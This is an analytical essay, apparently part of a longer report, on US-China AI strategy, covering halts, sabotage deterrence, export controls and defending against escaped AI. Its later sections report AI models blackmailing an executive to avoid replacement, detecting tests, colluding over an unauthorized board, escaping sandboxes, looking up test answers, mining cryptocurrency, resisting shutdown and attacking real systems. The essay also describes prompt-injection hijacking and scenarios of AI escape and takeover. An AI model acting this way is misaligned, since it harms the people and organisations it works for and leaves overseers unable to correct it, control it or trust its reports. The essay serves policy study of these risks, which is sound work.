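A halt doesn't require either side to trust the other with safety methods, but each has to be sure that the other has stopped. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect a superintelligence built soon to escape control by default. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want governments to start by building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor dangerous AI work and shut it down. Governments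 could build it before they agreed on how dangerous AI is, and use it if they later wanted a halt. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

The institute's researchers filled in many of the details in a draft agreement of November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would be legal but monitored. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips where inspectors could check on them. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems.

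Chips are sensible to monitor because a cutting-edge model takes many thousands of them, which are hard to hide. Inspectors might still learn a country's secrets, but an agreement can limit what they see. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing the monitoring equipment in public and paying people to find flaws, to keep either side from building a backdoor into it. They also say that methods for verifying how a chip is used are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering.

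A group of 16 H100s is small enough to escape inspection, but at ordinary efficiency it would need about five years to complete even the largest legal training run, and about a century to match GPT-4. A country that hid only one such group would not reach superintelligence soon. It would have to hide thousands of chips, or hide many small groups and find a way to make them work together.

The larger problem is that the same results require less and less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the hidden chips could train a model that matches GPT-4 in about seven months instead of a century. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. But research is much harder to monitor than a data center, because a few people can develop ideas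 on paper and test them on a small scale with ordinary computers. Progress would probably slow during a halt, since fewer people would be working with less equipment, but nobody can say by how much.

A country that suspected cheating would also have to act before the cheater finished. Aschenbrenner's objection, that a few months of secret work could win a decisive advantage, is strongest if the halt begins when AI is already close to superintelligence. An earlier halt would leave more time to catch a violation, but fewer governments would see the need for it.

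*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Self-interest alone can keep both sides to the pact, but when the prize for supremacy is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A country that is very close behind would be giving up a good chance of winning, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share discoveries in exchange for restraint. The model is too abstract to show whether the bargain would work with China in late 2026, when it is months behind in models and further behind in computing power.

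Barnett and Scher rate a halt as the safest of the four futures they consider, with a low risk of misuse, war and loss of control, but a medium risk of locking in a bad global order. An organization able to monitor and stop large computing projects everywhere would have great power, which governments would have to limit. Barnett and Scher also admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve and is not a complete strategy, because people would eventually have to decide whether to start again.

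### Stopping the rival by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a kind of restraint that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI and later took charge of AI at Meta. They call this restraint mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

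Suppose China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence. The Americans could dominate China if they kept control of it, and if they lost control, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. China would have good reason to sabotage the project either way, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. If both governments expect sabotage, neither gains much from an all-out attempt to build superintelligence.

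This is the only response supported by concerns about both loss of control and mutual threat. A government would want to stop the rival whether it worried only about being dominated or only about an AI escaping control.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this situation, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spies finding out what the rival is doing. Insiders or hackers might then quietly damage the training process. If this failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center.

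The incentive to sabotage the rival's program is strong. Let W be the value to us of a world where the rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a world where nobody builds one is worth 1. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of losing control, letting it finish is worth 0.8 × W. Suppose sabotage is certain to work but may start a war as bad as extinction. Someone who puts W at 0.5 should accept almost a 60 percent risk of that war. Even someone who would be happy for the rival to win, and puts W at 1, should accept almost 20 percent. If sabotage had only an even chance of working, the limits would be about 43 and 11 percent. Governments would probably be more cautious, since they would doubt both the danger and their own estimates, but the calculation shows why someone who believed in the danger might attack.

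There are serious doubts about whether the threat could keep the peace:

**Detection.** Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its project, unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack if some missiles survive. A country must therefore know when the rival's project has become too dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to draw the line where AI begins to improve itself rapidly by doing AI research without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in April 2025 that this process might be too fast for anyone to notice and respond. It may also have no clear beginning, since AI already helps build its successors.

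Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence does not require perfect information and that states can learn a lot by spying on AI companies, whose security is poor. A government considering a secret project would have to assume that somebody might find out. This is a fair answer for today's huge projects. Barnett and Scher agree that rivals can probably see enough while training still takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They also point out that security would have to stop terrorists from stealing an AI while still letting rival governments watch and sabotage it. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want American companies to become much harder to spy on, which would undermine this kind of deterrence.

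Attacking a rival's data center could start a war between two countries with nuclear weapons. The proposal tries to reduce this risk by starting with covert sabotage, settling in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and building data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These steps would help, but a government that has just lost its most important project may retaliate however restrained the attack was. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such threats as high, the same as in an American race for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn of such a war, but they include "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to racing. They think war is especially likely if a country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination, and such a promise would be hard to believe from either side.

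**Feasibility.** The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed around a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer could likewise keep copies of its model in several places and resume work after an attack. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the proposal's defense, sabotage only has to delay a project, and a state could repeat it, but the victim would learn from each attack how to protect itself. Tampering with training might also damage the safeguards, leaving the rival with an AI that was just as powerful and harder to control.

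The threat of sabotage also has to be mutual. If American data centers were well protected and Chinese ones were not, the United States could use sabotage to hold China back while continuing its own race for dominance.

Even if everything worked, the two countries would be stuck watching each other and preparing to attack. Barnett and Scher treat this standoff as a possible step toward a verified halt. The threats would slow development, and governments that had learned to track each other's projects would have part of what an agreement requires.

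### Export controls as delay

Export controls are a milder way to hold a rival back. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to protect its lead in AI. Such controls slow the rival's program but don't make it safer.

The value of the delay depends on what happens in the meantime. In the example where a controlled AI gives perfect protection, reducing the rival's chance of being first from 50 to 24 percent would lower the danger from 12.5 to about 9 percent. If a controlled AI gives no protection, delaying the rival's AI doesn't make it less dangerous. The danger then stays at 24 percent until somebody uses the extra time to negotiate a halt or find a better control method that the rival will adopt.

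Controls may also hinder both. Bucknall and colleagues note that the controls have already affected cooperation between the two governments. A country that can't buy enough chips has more reason to make its own and to find ways of training AI with fewer of them. A treaty based on counting chips would then be harder to verify, because there would be more chip production to track and training would need fewer chips. If the controls leave China far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to have a chance, they could produce the reckless competitor that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn about.

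## Can a controlled AI protect against an uncontrolled one?

Treaties, threats and export controls may fail to stop a rival from building a superintelligence and losing control of it. A country that still controlled its own would then have to hope that its AI could defend it. In the worked example, with our safer program ahead, the total danger was 5 percent if such a defense always worked and 24 percent if it never did. Senator Cruz and Representative Casar can therefore agree that AI might escape and still disagree about what America should do. Cruz is counting on such a defense, but in Casar's picture of the cliff, nobody is left to provide one.

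A defense would also have to keep working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could cause a catastrophe at many stages of its development, including long after the first AGI. A defense that stops 99 percent of escapes has about a 90 percent chance of stopping ten in a row, but only a 37 percent chance of stopping a hundred, unless it improves.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes the best-known argument that defense can work. Its name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which players take turns claiming cells and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

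Christiano has no such proof for the real world, so he calls his version an assumption. The assumption is that people with similar resources and an AI that worked for them could use any plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future. He uses "influence" to mean things like money, knowledge and machines, which people could use once they had decided what they wanted.

Suppose an escaped AI controls 5 percent of the world's wealth and computing power, and people with controlled AI have the other 95 percent. The escaped AI finds a way to double its holdings every year, perhaps by building factories that build more factories. The controlled AI can do the same. After ten years both sides have about a thousand times what they started with, and the escaped AI still has 5 percent.

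If this is right, a rival's failure would make the world lose a small share of its future instead of all of it. The size of the loss would depend on how much of the world's resources people with controlled AI held when the rival's AI escaped. A country that made its own AI safe would increase the share of resources those people held.

The result depends on both sides growing at the same speed. If the escaped AI tripled its holdings every year while everyone else's doubled, it would have more than half of the total after a little over seven years. There are several reasons why it might grow faster:

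- Making an AI controllable may make it less capable. An escaped AI would not have to stop and wait for people to approve its plans.
- People may not let their AI copy the best strategy. They may fail to understand it, or insist on a worse one. Christiano thinks they could avoid some of these mistakes by giving broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in charge of it, but they would have to trust the AI with the details.
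- Some people will not try. They may care little about the distant future, or hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.
- Several escaped AIs might cooperate with one another more easily than governments do.

Measuring safety in shares works best for a peaceful contest over resources. Although a company with 5 percent of a market usually can't hurt its customers much, an AI with 5 percent of the world's computing power might be able to kill people even if controlled AIs had the other 95 percent.

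### What a head start adds

A country that was well ahead could use its AI to prepare before any rival's AI escaped. The controlled AI might look for flaws in important software, monitor computer networks, or do research on how to control the next generation of AI. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith calls this kind of work "AI for AI safety," the title of his earlier essay about it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

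He thinks of the situation as two feedback loops. In one, AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, trustworthy AI helps make the world safer, which lets people use more capable AI safely. The hope is that for some time AI will be good enough to greatly speed up the safety loop but not yet able to overpower people who take precautions. He warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely may take an enormous amount of work, and that people may have to do it fast.

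Computing power determines how many copies of an AI can work at once. If two countries' models were equally efficient, the country with ten times as much computing power could have ten times as many AI researchers looking for weaknesses. But that advantage can disappear if the leader stops improving its models. Using the estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half.

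These times are uncertain. The study Carlsmith relies on puts the halving time at 5 to 14 months, so a group with a tenth of the computing power might need anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. He also notes that AI that does research could shorten these times, even though progress would probably slow during a pause.

A pause therefore makes defense harder in a way that the earlier comparison of racing and slowing down left out. The leader gets time to make its AI trustworthy, but any group that ignores the pause gets closer to building an AI as strong as the leader's. The leader can partly make up for this by using the AI it already has to repair the world's defenses during the pause.

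Another reason for hope is that the first AI to escape may not be very strong. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* discusses why an AI might try to take over even if it would probably fail. An AI that has goals it wants to protect and expects its developer to replace it within months may see a small chance as better than none. It might also overestimate its abilities. In that case, people would face a series of weaker AIs before a superintelligence, and could learn from each.

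### Byrnes's objection

In a 2022 essay called *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that a controlled AI could protect against an escaped one. He believes the escaped AI would have advantages that the controlled one could not copy.

An uncontrolled AI could steal money and computers, lie to the public, and set governments against each other. It could start a war or a pandemic, or shut down a power grid, and use the confusion to gain ground. A controlled AI that did any of these things would harm the people it was supposed to protect. Strategy stealing, in which the defender copies the attacker's strategy, fails here because the defender has to avoid harm that the attacker does not care about.

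Suppose the escaped AI in the earlier example destroys nine-tenths of what everyone else has and keeps its own holdings safe. Its share rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent. The defenders could try to do the same to the escaped AI, but they would have to find its holdings first, and they could not poison the air or bring down the internet to destroy them.

An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make new chips would have a reason not to kill everyone, because it couldn't keep running without them. Byrnes thinks this protection would last for years rather than decades, because an AI able to do all human work would eventually be able to keep itself running. Even while it still depended on people, an AI could gain power that nobody could take back.

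A controlled AI would also have to obey the law, because it acts for people or companies that courts can punish. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that a good AI might not be allowed to stop a bad one. The law can allow exceptions in an emergency. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. But American courts couldn't authorize the same operation on computers in China, where they have no jurisdiction.

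Byrnes also mentions how hard it is to get people to act together. Defending the whole world would require governments, companies and the public to agree on what was happening while the AI tried to confuse them. Copies of an escaped AI might not have such disagreements with each other.

The defending AI could become a target. Rendall and colleagues note that the best AI systems are still vulnerable to clever manipulation by adversaries, and that an AI might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned systems. For example, a government might remove its AI's restrictions one by one because they were slowing it down in the fight. Rendall and colleagues think people's only chance to stop a misaligned AI would be before it became superintelligent.

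Byrnes's most basic point is that if nobody has learned to control such an AI when the first one appears, there will be no controlled AI to defend against it. This matters most if the rival is ahead, or if the control methods that seemed to work at home turn out to fail.

These are good reasons to doubt that defense would be close to perfect, but the escaped AI would also have disadvantages. It would start with almost no resources and would have to hide, so it couldn't build large data centers or buy chips in bulk under its own name. The defenders could work in the open, call the police, and switch off computers they legally controlled. Stealing and lying also work better when nobody expects them. If there were thousands of defending AIs, each about as capable as the escaped one, I expect their numbers would matter more than its lack of scruples. Their numbers would help much less if the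 escaped AI needed only one successful attack to kill most people.

### Why software is easier to defend than people

How well a defense works depends on what it has to protect. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, so a defender has to deal with all of them. In software, though, a defender can remove a weakness for good.

AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued that when both sides get better at finding software flaws, the improvement helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender fixes the ones it finds before release, and then an equally skilled attacker searches for the rest.

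| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Flaws the attacker can expect to find |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

The danger is greatest when both sides are moderately good at searching for flaws. If both are bad at it, most flaws remain but the attacker rarely finds them, and if both are very good, the defender has already fixed nearly all of them. A head start helps because it lets the defender search with a better tool than the attacker has. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the defender finds and fixes 99. An attacker able to find only half of all flaws has a 50 percent chance of finding the last one, compared with 99 percent if it searched as well as the defender.

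A fix also has to reach the computers that need it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed it, including many in British hospitals. Some equipment, such as old industrial machinery, may never get a fix.

Human bodies are much harder to fix. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But American and British regulators did not authorize the first vaccines until December, after months of trials, and most people worldwide had to wait longer. A controlled AI might design a vaccine in an hour, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and nurses would have to give them.

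People can prepare for an unknown disease by cleaning indoor air, storing protective masks and testing sewage for new viruses. These measures work against many diseases, but somebody has to put them in place beforehand. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI gives more people dangerous abilities, and that defenses may not improve fast enough.

An escaped AI could choose the kind of attack most likely to succeed. If a defense would stop 95 percent of cyberattacks but only half of attacks with a new disease, its chance of stopping an AI capable of both is at most 50 percent. Progress in cybersecurity alone is therefore not enough evidence that a controlled AI would keep people safe, although it would make it harder for an escaped AI to spread and to get the money and equipment it needed.

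### Early access for defenders in 2026

In 2026, AI companies tried giving defenders a head start. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to companies and organizations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws first.

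Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But developers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by the time of the announcement. Finding flaws had become much faster than checking and repairing them.

Some organizations caught up quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said later in April that its newest version fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. A version released in February had fixed 22 found by an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla argued that a program has a finite number of flaws and that defenders might eventually find them all, which would put Firefox near the bottom of the table above. But Mozilla has skilled engineers and can update most copies of its browser automatically, which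 a hospital with old equipment can't do.

OpenAI also restricted its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers in September. It was the first model the company rated a "Critical" danger in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI and Axios, the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

How long such a head start lasts depends largely on open models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't take them back or see what people do with them. In April the security company Aisle showed eight models the code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. All eight recognized the flaw, including a small open model. Their task was much easier than Mythos Preview's, since Aisle had already picked out the right code, but the result suggests that parts of the ability were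 available to everyone from the beginning.

Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind in general ability. If they are equally far behind in finding flaws, defenders have about half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. The gap in finding flaws could be shorter or longer.

A six-month lead is useful but may not be enough. If defenders knew of 1,000 serious flaws and repaired half of the remaining ones every two months, 125 would be left after six months. If they repaired half every two weeks, almost none would remain. Faster repairs may therefore help defenders as much as a longer lead.

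These efforts show that a company that is ahead can use its lead to protect others, including people in rival countries who use the same software. But they depended on the company choosing to do so. If a less careful developer had been ahead, or a government that wanted to keep the flaws for its own spies, attackers could have used those months instead. So far, defenders have also mostly been preparing for human attackers and for AI much weaker than superintelligence.

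### Repair, containment and prevention

A controlled AI could protect people by repairing weaknesses before an attack, finding and containing an AI that had escaped, or preventing the rival from building a dangerous AI. These methods differ in how well they would work against a superintelligence and how much they would threaten the rival.

Fixing weaknesses threatens the rival least. If an American AI finds a flaw in software that both countries use, publishing the fix makes Chinese computers safer too. Publishing a better way to filter air would also help both countries. Fixing software flaws has some drawbacks, because a government can no longer use a fixed flaw for spying, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong. But a country can do much of this work without its rival's permission and without gaining any power over that rival.

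Containing an uncontrolled AI is harder for one country to do alone. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to a report by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. OpenAI still needed about a week to learn that the agents were probably its own. A superintelligence could spread to other countries in that time.

A controlled AI might notice an attack much sooner and could shut down infected computers at home. To act in the rival's data centers, it would need permission or have to break in. The rival might not believe that containment was the only purpose, particularly if the rival had not yet admitted to losing control of its own AI. The two governments could agree on whom to call and what evidence to share, but they would probably have to do so before the emergency.

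Prevention would protect people best if it worked, because nobody would have to fight a superintelligence. It may also be the only protection that lasts. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a future in which people can make AI obey them but nobody stops others from building more of it. More and more AI systems would then be able to improve themselves, and each would be another chance for something to go wrong. Even a defense that stopped 99 percent of them would probably fail eventually.

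AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a step that would end this danger. A commenter on Herd's post points out that people use the term both for taking control of the world forever and for only keeping any other AI from doing so for the foreseeable future. The commenter thinks the second might be much easier.

Using a controlled AI only to stop others from building dangerous AI would be much less ambitious than using it to control a rival country, but the rival might not see much difference. To be sure that nobody in China was building dangerous AI, the United States would need to know what Chinese researchers were doing and be able to stop them against their government's wishes. An AI that could do this could probably do many other things to China as well. If China had such an AI, the United States would face the same threat.

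Carlsmith sees a similar problem in plans for one country to impose limits on everyone else. A domestic regulator can forbid an unsafe AI without owning one, just as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft without making any. No neutral authority has that kind of power between countries, so the government enforcing the ban would probably be the one with the strongest AI. Because research is much harder to monitor than data centers, being confident that no secret project existed would take a level of surveillance he finds "extremely scary," even with technology to protect people's privacy.

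A treaty could reduce the threat by giving both countries the same inspection rights and limits. Prevention would then depend on the rival's consent, and a controlled AI might help by checking that both sides kept their promises. Without consent, prevention would require force or the threat of force. As with sabotage, the rival would have reason to act before the controlled AI was ready.

One difficulty with a country winning the race and then using its AI to keep everyone safe is that more certain protection requires more power over its rival. If American leaders promised to use superintelligence only to stop dangerous AI, Chinese leaders would have to rely on every future American government to keep that promise. They might prefer to build their own AI, even if they thought it had a 20 percent chance of escaping their control.

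## Are the American and Chinese programs equally dangerous?

In the worked example, both countries had a 20 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, because premise 2 of the original argument is that the rival's AI is as likely to escape as ours. Senator Cruz says that China sets no safety limits, which would make its AI more dangerous than America's. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese AI may not yet be advanced enough to pose the risks Americans are debating.

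A program with better safeguards can still be more dangerous if its models are more capable. The danger depends on how often the models misbehave, how well the developers guard against it, and how much the models can do when the safeguards fail. Suppose a careless developer's model escapes its test environment in 10 of every 100 tests and can do serious harm in 1 of every 100 of those escapes. A careful developer's stronger model escapes in only 2 of every 100 tests but can do serious harm in 20 of every 100 escapes. The careless developer's model could then do serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 tests, and the careful developer's model in 4.

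### How often the models misbehave

The best-known comparison is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, in which a Chinese model behaved much like the American ones. Researchers gave AI models the job of handling email at an invented company. From the messages, each model could learn that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 79 percent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave in ordinary office work.

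*AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 scenarios of a similar kind. The scenarios varied whether the AI faced a threat and whether it had an opportunity to misbehave. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer's country | Average rate of misbehavior | Highest rate in any condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 62.1% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 54.6% | 76.6% |
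| Grok 4.20 | United States | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | near 0% | near 0% |

OpenAI's models had moderately low rates of misbehavior. Misbehavior almost disappeared when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. DeepSeek-R1 falls in the middle of the American range, but it came out in January 2025, about a year before most of the others, so its result is weak evidence about current Chinese models.

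The differences among American developers matter because the safety of a country's program depends on all its leading developers. If three American companies had independent 2, 5 and 20 percent chances of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 25 percent. One careless company can therefore make the American program dangerous even if the others are very careful.

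Even the ranking of individual models is uncertain. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and found that its misbehavior differed several-fold between two configurations. Kimi K3 also almost always detected that it was being tested, even when it behaved well. A low misbehavior score can therefore mean either that a model is trustworthy or that it behaved well because it detected the test.

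The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found larger national differences when it tested how easily outsiders could make a model do harm. One method is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. In the center's September 2025 evaluation, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

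The center belongs to a government that wants people to use American AI, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap mostly concerns misuse, though. A model that refuses to help criminals may still break rules unprompted, and this is the behavior that could lead to loss of control.

### The escapes of 2026

The most serious known cases of 2026 involved American models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately in a cybersecurity test, but they exchanged messages on an unauthorized board before and during the July attack on Hugging Face. More than half of them joined the attack. METR, which investigated, said the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

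Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. Meta also reported that a model had escaped a testing environment. The British government's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations.

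The best-known Chinese case was milder. Frontier Security, an American research firm, was testing Kimi K3 in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the model got online, looked up the test's answers and used them. It did not attack any outside system.

The developers themselves reported another Chinese case. Around the end of 2025, researchers working with Alibaba published a paper on an agent called ROME. They wrote that during training the agent had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, although nobody had told it to do either. A security system detected the activity first.

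These cases show that models from both countries sometimes break out of the limits developers set. They do not show which country's models do it more often, because nobody knows how many tests each country ran or how many incidents went unreported. A company that tests its agents on difficult hacking tasks will find more problems than one that doesn't. American companies also tested some models before release or with safeguards deliberately lowered, while Frontier Security tested a version of Kimi K3 that anyone could download.

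American and Chinese developers also differ in how they disclose incidents. The American companies described most of theirs themselves, though Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew its own agents had carried it out. An outside firm revealed the Kimi K3 case, and Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The ROME paper shows that Chinese researchers sometimes report such problems. The smaller number of known Chinese incidents could mean that Chinese models behave better, that they are too weak to cause serious incidents, or that their developers disclose less.

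### Does China set no safety limits?

Cruz's claim is false as he stated it. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the country's internet regulator finished its rules for generative AI, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Many public services must pass a security assessment before release. In May 2026 the regulator and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a danger of AI agents. Under the policy, developers must improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

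In September, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments and into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. Many American researchers worry about the same dangers.

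The framework recommends that AI always remain under human control, but it also calls promoting innovation the first priority. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* reports that it asks developers to limit agents' permissions and get human approval for high-risk actions. Companies face no penalties for ignoring the framework itself, but OhmyNews describes it as the top of a system in which general principles lead to national standards and then to industry rules. How much it changes what developers do will depend on those later rules and how strictly officials enforce them.

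The existing binding rules also leave a gap. The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt AI that companies develop only for internal use, but a superintelligence could escape from a developer's own computers long before anyone offered it to the public. The required tests have focused on matters such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy, and teaching a superintelligence to avoid forbidden topics would do little to reduce that danger.

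A fairer version of Cruz's claim is that China has many rules for AI but few that would prevent loss of control during development. The same is largely true of the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Otherwise, the country relies heavily on the companies' own policies. Neither country has a law that forbids a company from training a model simply because it might escape control.

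American companies publish more than Chinese ones about how they would handle dangerous abilities in their models. Their safety frameworks usually list these abilities, how the company will test for them, and the protections a model needs before release. A METR review of such policies in December 2025 covered twelve companies, none of them Chinese. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a similar framework with warning levels for dangers including deception and self-replication. It does not commit Chinese companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek to anything.

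A published commitment may be weak. Anthropic, for example, abandoned its pledge to pause. A company can also describe excellent tests and then misjudge the results or connect a test to the internet by mistake, as happened in several of the year's incidents. A less open company might have good safeguards that outsiders never see, but nobody can give it much credit without evidence.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on their safety practices. These were the overall grades in its December 2025 index:

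| Grade | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| C | Google DeepMind | |
| D | xAI, Meta | Z.ai, DeepSeek |
| D− | | Alibaba Cloud |

The Chinese companies received lower grades than the three best American ones but about the same as the other two. Some of the difference may arise because the index relies on published information and companies' answers to a survey, which favors companies that explain their policies in public. The institute acknowledged in the index's earlier 2025 edition that voluntary disclosure is less common in China, where companies rely more on government regulation.

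The best American companies have better safety practices than most of their competitors. But the experts did not think any company was ready to prevent a catastrophe from AI at least as capable as humans, and no company received more than a D for its plans to do so.

### A weaker program can become more dangerous

Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American developers were discussing, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks," though he acknowledged the need for balance.

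Tests of hacking ability support him. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and with leading American models:

| Task | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2 |
| Running code of its choice through flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page programs in Chrome | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average for the strongest models |
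| Working through a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 steps on average for the stronger models |

The first two rows come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In the third row, Kimi K3's result comes from Anzen Research and the comparison figure comes from CAISI. The results were preliminary, and the agencies could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3.

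An AI that can barely get through a hard cyberattack is less likely to evade people trying to shut it down. On hacking ability alone, an escaped Kimi K3 would probably have been less dangerous than an escaped leading American model in mid-2026. But CAISI also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the evaluation. The agencies tested the American models with some protections switched off, but the public versions had them switched on. The public could therefore use a larger share of Kimi K3's weaker hacking abilities than of the American models' abilities.

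Its weakness may not last long. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before current frontier hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). In the invented example at the start of this section, the careless developer's model caused serious harm once in 1,000 tests. If it became as capable as the careful developer's model and still escaped as often as it does now, it would cause serious harm 20 times in 1,000, five times as often as the careful developer's model.

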